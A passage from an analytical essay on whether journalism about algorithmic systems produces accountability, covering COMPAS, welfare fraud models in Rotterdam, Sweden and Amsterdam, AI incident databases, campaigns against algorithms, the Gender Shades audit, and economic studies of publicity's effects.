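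This seriously weakens the article's claim that the software is "biased against blacks", if that means the formula was worse at judging Black defendants. The gap can still harm people who got a high score and never reoffended. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. COMPAS could then predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how much more crime Black defendants commit. Broward's records contain no separate measure of crime, so they can't show whether this happened.

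### What happened in the courts

The reporters could not show that the scores kept people in jail in Broward County. Defendants with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but they may also have been poorer and less able to pay bail. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most release hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

The evidence from Wisconsin is more direct. In 2013 Judge James Babler rejected a plea deal for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, after seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, but Babler sentenced Zilly to two years in prison. Northpointe's founder later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

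Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, was already challenging the use of his score when the article appeared. In July 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the reports given to judges to carry warnings, including one about possible racial disparities. The court had heard the arguments a month before the article was published. But the ruling cited ProPublica's analysis, and the reporters can take some credit for the warning about race.

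Governments kept using risk scores after *Machine Bias* came out, and in one respect expanded their use. At the time of publication, Congress was considering a bill to require risk assessments in federal prisons, and it imposed that requirement in the First Step Act of 2018.

### Rotterdam

The argument over COMPAS led academics to list dozens of definitions of fairness. In an investigation with the magazine *WIRED*, the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) applied two of them to a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam.

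From 2017 to 2021, the model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. In some investigations, officials visited recipients' homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance. None explicitly recorded ethnicity, according to *WIRED*'s article as carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, but about 20 concerned language.

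*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes nearly two years of records requests and negotiation. Rotterdam handed over the code and eventually the working model. It refused to release the training data (the past cases the model had learned from) and sent charts summarising it instead. But the city had mistakenly left the data, without names, in the file behind the charts.

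The reporters had the model on their own computers, so they could test it on altered data. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the top tenth of scores. When the reporters did the same with the entries for Dutch proficiency, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the top tenth as people with good Dutch. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the top group as one of a single Dutch man.

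In the original data, parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the reporters changed only whether people had a child in the experiment, that figure fell to about 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tended to have. But changing one trait alone can create improbable people, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler, whose scores are weak evidence about real recipients.

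A more basic flaw was that the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Age still influenced the score more than any other factor.

Braun and colleagues showed that being a woman raised a person's score. They could not determine whether women broke the rules more or less often than men, because the city did not release the outcomes of past investigations.

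Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It also agreed that the language questions were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city had suspended the model in 2021, more than a year before publication, after failing to remove the bias. The article therefore did not cause the suspension, but it did show residents how the system had scored them. In 2023 the city was working on a replacement and declined to share the details.

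### Sweden

In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained outcome data for a model they never saw. The Social Insurance Agency used the model to select parents for fraud checks when they claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency refused nearly all the reporters' requests for three years. The reporters then found that a supervisory body had used the agency's data in a critical 2018 report, and that body gave them the data.

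The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each had found a mistake in the claim. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports tested the results against six definitions of fairness, and the answer depended on the definition:

| Comparison | Selected for investigation | Selected despite making no mistake | Selections that found a mistake |
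|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | Over 1.5 times as often | Over 1.7 times as often | Less often (men 1.08 times as often) |
| Foreign compared with Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times as often | 2.4 times as often | 1.20 times as often |
| No degree compared with a degree | Over 3.3 times as often | Over 3 times as often | 1.19 times as often |
| Below compared with above median income | 2.97 times as often | Over 3 times as often | 1.09 times as often |

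People with a foreign background faced many more unnecessary investigations. The agency could cite in its defence that the model was right about them more often, but the random sample showed that the model flagged them more than their share of mistakes justified and tended to miss mistakes by people with a Swedish background.

The result for women is harder to defend because women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, so the agency can't explain it by a difference in base rates. But the ratios compare small rates. The model selected only about 0.5 percent of the 977,730 applicants, and nearly everyone who made no mistake, in every group, avoided an investigation.

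The agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that an investigation isn't a disadvantage, since a human makes the final decision. That is a poor answer, because the agency withholds payments during an investigation and some parents could not cover basic costs. The 2017 data would have passed the agency's own fairness check, but the reporters calculated that this check would have let the model select nearly four times as many women as men.

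In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), listed the Lighthouse article among the reasons. The agency stopped using the model about six weeks later. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because there was no longer anything to inspect.

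Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency gave other reasons for stopping. It said that it wanted to check whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI law, and that data from employers now helped it to verify claims. Both may be true, but the agency had dismissed its supervisor's criticism in 2018 and defended the model in November 2024, so the inquiry probably affected the timing. The reporters deserve most of the credit for the inquiry and some for the withdrawal.

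In February 2026, Sweden's equality ombudsman opposed proposals to let authorities use personal data for more purposes, citing risks of discrimination (Diskrimineringsombudsmannen, *DO:s yttrande över Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, 2026).

### Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults from the start. In 2023, officials told Lighthouse Reports that they were building a "fair" model, according to the newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The model, Smart Check, would help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city had good reason to be careful, since the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The newspaper Trouw, which later covered Smart Check with Lighthouse and *MIT Technology Review*, had helped expose that scandal.

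Through a records request, the reporters obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had performed with real applicants, so they could track how the bias changed between versions. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others, and the differences shrank. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead.

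Reweighting can balance a model's errors on old cases, but new applicants may differ from the people in those cases. A short pilot also produces few errors in each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective enough and dropped it. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, gives September 2023 as the system's end date and still listed it as out of use two years later. The joint investigation appeared in June 2025, so it did not cause the decision. Earlier reporting may have contributed by making the city want to avoid another welfare scandal, which would be an example of the "spark" that Schillemans and Jacobs describe.

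People involved in the project drew opposite lessons from it. In the *MIT Technology Review* article, carried by the Pulitzer Center, the consultant Paul de Koning saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more open system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it threatened welfare recipients' rights in ways no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot partly supports both views. The city's checks caught the problem before the model went into regular use, but years of careful work had not produced a fair model.

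### Publishing the data

ProPublica published the Broward records and its reporters' code online as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. Northpointe used the data for its rebuttal, and Chouldechova used them to illustrate her proof. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, a group the original debate had mostly ignored.

Publishing the data also made it possible to find a mistake in the analysis. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off correctly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. They therefore kept too many reoffenders, which inflated the base rates and predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups, so the article's central finding still held.

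Lighthouse has continued the practice by publishing its Swedish data and code. It also had outside experts, including Chouldechova, review the methods for both Rotterdam and Sweden. However, publishing data can compromise people's privacy. The Broward files name the defendants. The Rotterdam reporters decided to delete the training data after publication, which protected welfare recipients but made the work harder to check.

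### When the measure decides the headline

A reporter could truthfully write that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants twice as often as white ones, or that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The Swedish figures support a similar choice of claims about people with a foreign background. But women fared worse than men on every measure in the table, so reporting that is much safer.

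One way to decide which errors matter most is to ask what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag leads to jail or a delayed payment, false positives matter most, because they harm people who did nothing wrong. But many risk tools began as a way to decide who needed drug treatment or other help. If a higher score brings help, a false negative means that someone misses out on it, and by that measure white defendants in Broward fared worse.

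The measure also requires a reliable record of who broke the rules. Sweden had one because the agency checked a random sample of people, regardless of earlier suspicion. In Rotterdam, random checks found some kind of violation in about 21 percent of cases, while about half the people in the training data had one on record. Police can't arrest people at random, so any study of COMPAS depends partly on whom they chose to arrest.

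Equal error rates would not satisfy everyone. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling a "smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality". Critics also object to judging people by the past behaviour of others who resemble them. Governments reply that they have to select cases somehow and that models find more violations than random selection does. According to Rotterdam's internal documents, its model performed 50 percent better than random selection. If that improvement applies to the 21 percent rate, 100 investigations would find about 32 violations instead of 21, and the city would have to decide whether finding 11 more violations justified the unequal treatment.

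## What happened after AI harms became public, counted across many cases

The best-known investigations of AI systems tend to be the ones that got results, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Researchers get a wider view from incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms that editors compile largely from news stories. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the volunteer-maintained AIAAIC repository, and a monitor from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

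### What followed 1,060 incidents

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, read the summaries of all 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC repository had received before December 2024. They selected the incidents in which someone had done more than issue a statement, and drew up ten types of response from a random sample of 200 of these.

They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to identify from each incident's summary and linked articles which responses had occurred and who had made them. To check the model, three people coded a sample of 200 incidents. The model's labels matched theirs 87 percent of the time for the responses and 79 percent for who had made them.

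| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Content removal or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, ban or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| End of the product or feature | 47 | 4% |

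One incident can appear in several rows. Most of the statements came from AI companies, and a statement could be an apology or a denial. Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update it. Tesla responded to a lawsuit over a crash by releasing the car's logs, which it said pointed to driver error.

The 7 percent for changes of law or policy includes companies' changes to their own policies. Governments and regulators made such changes in 54 incidents, or about 5 percent. South Korea's law against possessing sexually exploitative deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI) counts the same as TikTok's decision to publish its privacy policy in Dutch.

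The smallest figures are the least certain. If the model wrongly recorded the end of a product in just 2 percent of the incidents where no product ended, about 20 of the 47 recorded cases would be false. It may also have missed some real ones.

The data probably undercount slow consequences. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI is recorded as a lawsuit, but the company did not agree to settle until January 2026, more than a year after the cut-off. Lawsuits in some of the other 175 incidents may also have ended in payments since the cut-off.

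### The reporters' share

Regulators and other government bodies carried out 220 of the 357 investigations, news organisations 77 and AI companies 72. The press took part in about one investigation in five, but this share may seriously understate its role. Most of the incidents are in the repository because a journalist wrote about them. A reporter who uncovers a harm may appear only as the source of an entry, while the regulator who reads the story and opens a case counts as the investigator. For example, Xiao and colleagues cite the ban on Rite Aid's facial recognition as a regulator's penalty without mentioning the Reuters investigation that came first.

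Other errors overstate the role of journalists. Many news stories only report a lawsuit or an official announcement, so a link to an article doesn't mean that a journalist discovered anything. The model also got the actor wrong in about a fifth of the checks. The 77 is best understood as the number of incidents in which the model labelled journalists as investigators, which is much narrower than the number in which they made a difference.

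Xiao and colleagues write that journalistic investigations "rarely lead to accountability on their own". For example, ProPublica exposed problems with a violence-related analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had developed for Rikers Island, a New York jail complex, but the system stayed in use. In line with Bovens's definition of accountability, they mean that reporters cannot impose consequences themselves, though they still consider journalists critical to bringing harms to light. After the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools, there was a public outcry, then a government investigation of the messaging service Telegram, and later a new law. Xiao and colleagues base "rarely" on examples like these and do not count how many of the 77 investigations led to a penalty or reform.

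### What counts as a response

The share of companies that respond depends heavily on what counts as a response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses a much stricter definition than one that counts any public statement. It draws on a March 2025 download of the AI Incident Database, which then held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. Editors had tagged 163 of those reports as responses, and these covered 48 incidents.

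Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The other reports mostly quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist or regulator, or described how victims, parents and politicians had reacted. So when companies talk about an incident, it is usually because someone asked. Getting an answer is a real but modest effect of reporting. Even the five official statements contained almost nothing about what the company had learned or would do differently.

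Richards and colleagues also found that responses were no more common when it was clear who was to blame. The same organisation had built and run the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9 percent of the total and 29 percent of those with a response, and most of them involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and state and federal politicians called for new laws.

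This is weak evidence at best, since 29 percent of 48 is only 14 incidents. The tags also mix companies' answers with other people's reactions, and the editors began adding them only in 2023. An incident without a tag may still have drawn a response that nobody tagged.

For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases and used a language model to classify the responses in 6,893 of them. They added four groups of responses to an existing list of safety measures: corrections and restrictions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77 and 81 percent of the classified entries, depending on the database, contained at least one of these four, but an entry could count even if the only response was avoidance or denial.

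That percentage looks far more encouraging than Xiao's table, but it includes denials and excludes unclassified entries. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article for each entry, and an article written in the first week can't report a settlement reached three years later. They say they recorded the responses described in the articles and did not check whether anyone had carried them out or whether they had worked. Facebook's 2016 promise about housing ads would count as a response by this method, although ProPublica's retest showed that the company had not kept it.

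### Forty campaigns to end an algorithm

Ending the use of a system is one of the rarest outcomes and one of the hardest to fake. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 systems that critics wanted to stop, including chatbots, hiring software, welfare formulas and police tools. By the time of the study, 24 had ended in at least one place. From news articles, court papers and other public sources, the researchers built a timeline for each case and found six recurring phases:

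1. **Discovery:** outsiders learn that the system exists or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for example through an audit or a records request.
3. **Dissemination:** they spread the findings through the press, protests or social media.
4. **Dialogue:** the owner replies, often by disputing the evidence.
5. **Decision:** the owner keeps, repairs or drops the system, or a court or legislature decides for it.
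6. **Death:** the system goes out of use, and people harmed by its earlier decisions may seek redress.

Cases can skip phases or go back to earlier ones. For example, an Instagram user posted that Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, had given her harmful advice. An executive at the charity commented that she was lying, then deleted the comment after other users objected, and the charity dropped the chatbot.

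Owners chose to end most of the systems that were shut down. When a court or regulator ended a system, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement. In Arkansas, the campaign against a similar system took three years. The state paid $460,000 to three of the people affected, while hundreds of others got nothing.

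Legal action sometimes achieved more than voluntary withdrawal. The Idaho settlement, for example, guaranteed people their original budgets. In most of the cases where a system had already been in use, the owner stopped using it without reviewing the decisions it had influenced.

Johnson and colleagues also count a system as abandoned if a single customer stopped using it. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, but dozens of American cities had contracts with the company. A month later, the company changed its name to Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and kept versions of the algorithms in use.

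The 60 percent success rate can't be generalized to all campaigns, because the researchers hand-picked the 40 cases to cover a range of fields and needed enough public documents to build each timeline. A campaign that everyone ignored would leave few documents, so it had little chance of being selected. This also weakens their conclusion that press coverage was often a turning point. Testing that would require comparing similar campaigns that got no coverage, which their method tends to miss.

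### Oregon's child welfare tool

In the study's most striking example of press influence, Johnson and colleagues write that Oregon decided to halt a tool for screening reports of child abuse "just two weeks" after an Associated Press story. The details make the connection between the story and the decision look weaker.

The story, published on 29 April 2022 (Pulitzer Center, *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022), was mainly about a different tool. That tool, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, draws on records including births, mental health treatment and jail stays to score families from 1 to 20 on the risk that a child will go into foster care (Fortune, 2023). Researchers had found that it initially flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations.

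Oregon had modelled its own tool on Allegheny's, but used only child welfare data and added a "fairness correction" meant to reduce racial bias. On 19 May, 20 days after the story, the state's human services department told staff they would stop using the tool at the end of June. A spokesman said officials had long been considering a change to their investigations process, Ho and Burke (2022) reported for the Associated Press in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*. The tool could not work with the new process. Senator Ron Wyden, who had been worried about the state's algorithms for years, had contacted the department again after the April story.

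By the crediting test, the story played a fairly small role. Oregon had built a correction for racial bias, so it already knew of the risk. The timing fits, but 20 days is very little time to choose a new statewide screening process. The department's announcement, as Ho and Burke quote it, credits "extensive analysis" and does not mention the press. The story's most likely effect is that Wyden's renewed questions sped up a decision officials were already close to making.

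The tool that the Associated Press had actually investigated stayed in use. Allegheny County's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as in use since August 2016. The page also links to a reply from university researchers, who said the news agency had misdescribed their work, and to the county's own objections to the story.

The evidence for the Oregon link is also rather circular. The Associated Press itself pointed out that the state's decision came weeks after its earlier story. The AI Incident Database entry on the case appears to rest on one local newspaper's copy of the later AP report, and Johnson and colleagues, who searched the database for cases, cite the same report. A news agency's suggestion about its own influence could then become a research finding without a second source.

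### Which harms reach the record

All these counts include only harms that someone noticed, connected with an AI system and reported, and that an editor then added to a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rise in recorded incidents can come from more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use.

A search of the AI Incident Database shows how unstable counts of AI harm are. The search covered cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all the increase in cases came from three entries that each described many people, one of which drew on a statement from OpenAI about its users. Entries rose sixfold and cases rose at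 least 5,000-fold, but neither increase shows that chatbots became more dangerous.

Language and country affect which cases are included. Richards and colleagues note that the reports in the database are almost all in English and that a few people submitted hundreds of them. One of these submitters described searching for articles on an incident until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Johnson and colleagues had to search specifically for cases outside the United States and Europe because their first set contained so few.

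Coverage depends at least as much on how dramatic the harm is. A fatal crash is news the same day, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never become a story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that such slow harms are probably undercounted. It also notes that the record contains no child's own account. Every incident reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

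Another condition seems to be that someone is able and willing to speak. Megan Garcia had her son's chat logs and wanted the public to know what had happened to him. A parent investigated by Sweden's benefits agency probably didn't know that a model had selected them. In the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people, partly because users could see that there was an algorithm to complain about. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing system for more than a year before the public heard of it.

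An invented example shows how much this selection can change a percentage. Suppose AI systems cause 500 dramatic harms and 10,000 quiet ones. Victims get compensation in 10 percent of the dramatic cases and 1 percent of the quiet ones. A database records 40 percent of the dramatic cases and 1 percent of the quiet ones.

| | Dramatic | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
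| Harms with compensation | 50 | 100 | 150 (1.4%) |
| Harms in the database | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Database entries with compensation | 20 | 1 | 21 (7%) |

Someone using the database would conclude that victims get compensation five times as often as they do, even though every entry is accurate. The real bias could also run in the other direction, because confidential settlements and quiet software repairs may never be reported. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 6 percent in Xiao's table applies only to publicised harms.

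### What the news covers

News outlets favor some AI harms over others before any database editor selects from their coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias, which left about 163,000 links, and could download 42,853 of the articles. The language model GPT-4o identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 of these, from 27 countries, and sorted the effects into categories.

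| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The order was broadly similar across regions, with some differences. For example, content safety appeared in 15.6 percent of articles from the Middle East and 6.2 percent of those from Asia.

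These figures describe what journalists write about, including many harms that haven't happened. An article warning that AI could wipe out humanity counts the same as one about an actual case of discrimination. The model was also too unreliable on half of the 12 categories, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six on which it did best. One of the dropped categories covered failures of the systems themselves, so the table doesn't show how much attention car crashes or faulty software received.

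The sample also lacks a lot of investigative work. Paywalls and sign-up pages were among the main reasons the researchers could not download most of the articles, so they probably missed many stories from newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They had only articles in English, and none from Latin America.

### What companies told investors

Comparing news coverage with companies' own disclosures is one way to see what depends on the news. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks to the business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. The study used language models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, it had filings from both before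 and after the event.

Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not mention either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. A crash can cost a carmaker money, but people can rarely sue over damage to public debate.

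Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Publicity seldom changed the filings. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type a company had not previously disclosed, only 99 were followed by a mention, and some of those mentions may have been unrelated. However, the share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

If anything, the comparison overstates how much the companies disclosed, because a general warning about the right type of risk was enough to count. A company that leaves out a harm to the public is not necessarily breaking the law, since the rules exist to protect investors. But someone else then has to report the harm, and here too it helps if the victims can make themselves heard. For example, Alphabet's filings left out a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish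 news sites by 60 to 80 percent, but those sites, as news organisations, could publicise the harm themselves.

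## Comparisons that test whether publicity causes change

In April 2026, after a recall involving AI software, the Chinese carmaker Nio began telling investors about that type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues count this among the few cases in which a company added a risk to its filings after an incident. But they found that companies started disclosing AI risks at around the same time, after ChatGPT's release, rather than copying the companies that had done so first. A company in the news might have changed its filing anyway.

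The timing of coverage can also make a story seem to have caused a change that would have happened anyway. Reporters tend to cover a company when its problems are at their worst, and some problems ease on their own. Reporters may also hear about a problem because an agency is already working on it, as NHTSA was when the *Post* counted Tesla's crashes.

A comparison group helps show whether publicity caused a change. Suppose complaints about ten companies fall from 100 a month to 70 after newspapers criticise them, while complaints about ten similar companies that nobody wrote about fall from 100 to 80. This suggests that the stories caused about 10 of the 30 fewer complaints. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the stories, which is doubtful when reporters choose whom to write about. The best studies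 therefore use publicity that reached some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being measured.

### Naming companies with biased face analysis

The closest evidence on AI comes from an audit by academic researchers, not reporters. "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies a face as male or female. The test used photographs of members of parliament, with a fairly even mix of sexes and skin tones, and the software made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017. They published the study with the companies' names in February 2018, and *The New York Times* covered it that month.

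Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did worst and best:

| | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
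|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The audit does well on the crediting test. All three named companies released new versions of their systems within about six months of receiving the findings, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit in their announcements. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, but their paper explained how to rebuild the set, and IBM reported results on its own version. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those photographs.

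The comparison with Amazon and Kairos adds less than it seems. Nobody tested either company in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. They were also not isolated from the publicity. Kairos's chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit, which is partly why the researchers chose the company. They chose Amazon after revelations that it was promoting face recognition to the police.

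The comparison also covers only five companies. If naming had no effect and the three named companies were a random pick from the five, they would still have the three lowest error rates one time in ten. That ranking is the most favourable one possible for the named companies, so a study of this size could not have met the usual one-in-twenty standard for ruling out chance. Buolamwini also had a stake in the answer because she had led the audit whose influence the second study measured.

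The study also can't separate the effect of news coverage from that of the private warning. IBM released its new version about two weeks after the *Times* article, but by then it had known about the findings for two months. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several rivals at once pressured each to keep up with the others. That is plausible for software that business customers can easily compare, though the study did not test it.

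### Publicity and workplace violations

Economists have studied publicity in industries that are older and have many more companies than AI. If fear of exposure restrains a company, it should behave worse when local reporters disappear. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) tested this using 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015.

The closures affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities belonging to listed companies. Heese and colleagues counted the penalties that federal agencies imposed on each facility in the three years before and after a closure, and compared the change with that at facilities elsewhere in the same state. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent relative to the comparison group. The average closure was followed by about $1.2 million in extra penalties over three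 years, across about 41 facilities.

Newspapers close in declining towns, where struggling factories may also cut corners, so decline could explain both the closures and the violations. Heese and colleagues therefore looked at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety. Violations and penalties rose after those closures too, and the increase was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper.

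The study's main weakness is that it counts only violations that the authorities detected. If inspectors used to get tips from newspaper stories, they would miss some violations after a closure, and the true increase would be larger. Two other results suggest that behaviour did get worse. The number of workplace safety inspections did not change significantly after a closure, and releases of toxic chemicals, which the study measured separately, rose by about 18 percent.

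The 15.2 percent figure is less reliable than the direction of the change. Most facilities had no penalty in a typical year, and zero has no logarithm, so Heese and colleagues added one dollar to every total before taking logs. A percentage calculated this way depends partly on whether penalties are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. They say their results also held with a different statistical method.

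This design can detect the "spark" that Schillemans and Jacobs describe, which the crediting test misses. But because it doesn't follow individual stories, it can't show what any particular investigation achieves.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson examined individual press releases. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an employer's penalties passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, but did not announce the rule. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was much more likely to appear in the news.

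Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at *other* workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and estimated that one press release reduced their violations by 73 percent. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), explains the calculation:

1. Neighbours of a workplace with a penalty just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of one just below it.
2. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule consistently, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points.
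3. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release that OSHA actually issued.
4. The neighbours of workplaces below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, and 1.7 is about 73 percent of that.

The third step assumes that crossing the cutoff affected the neighbours only through the press release. Johnson's checks support this, because he found no effect from invented cutoffs at other amounts or from press releases about companies in other sectors. Inspections prompted by deaths or serious accidents also became less common near workplaces above the cutoff.

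Employers may have had practical reasons to worry. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, cites a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. However, the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers who can already make demands.

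The study's main weakness as evidence about journalism is that OSHA, not a reporter, discovered the violations. Each story came with an official finding and a fine, which an employer can't dismiss as easily as a reporter's allegation. The size of the effect also calls for some caution, because Johnson estimated in his draft that one press release improved compliance as much as at least 40 inspections would, but his published estimate is 210.

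### Foreign coverage of Russian companies

The two studies of American workplaces offer little evidence on what news stories do to the companies they criticise. In his 2017 draft, Johnson also found large improvements at the publicised workplaces themselves, but he called this result suggestive because the sample was small. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) examines the question in Russia between 1999 and 2002, when company insiders often cheated outside shareholders and the courts did little to stop them. On the day of a shareholders' meeting, one company moved it to a place too far away for most shareholders to reach, then approved a share issue that reduced the value of their stakes.

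The 2006 working paper by Dyck and colleagues covers 98 such incidents taken from a Russian investment bank's weekly bulletin. The *Financial Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* reported 17 of them, and the company wholly or partly backed down in 10 of the 17 (59 percent). It did so in 18 of the other 81 (22 percent). One more article in either newspaper raised the chance of a reversal by about five percentage points. Coverage in Russian newspapers had no measurable effect, even when it appeared in a newspaper that the two foreign ones jointly published.

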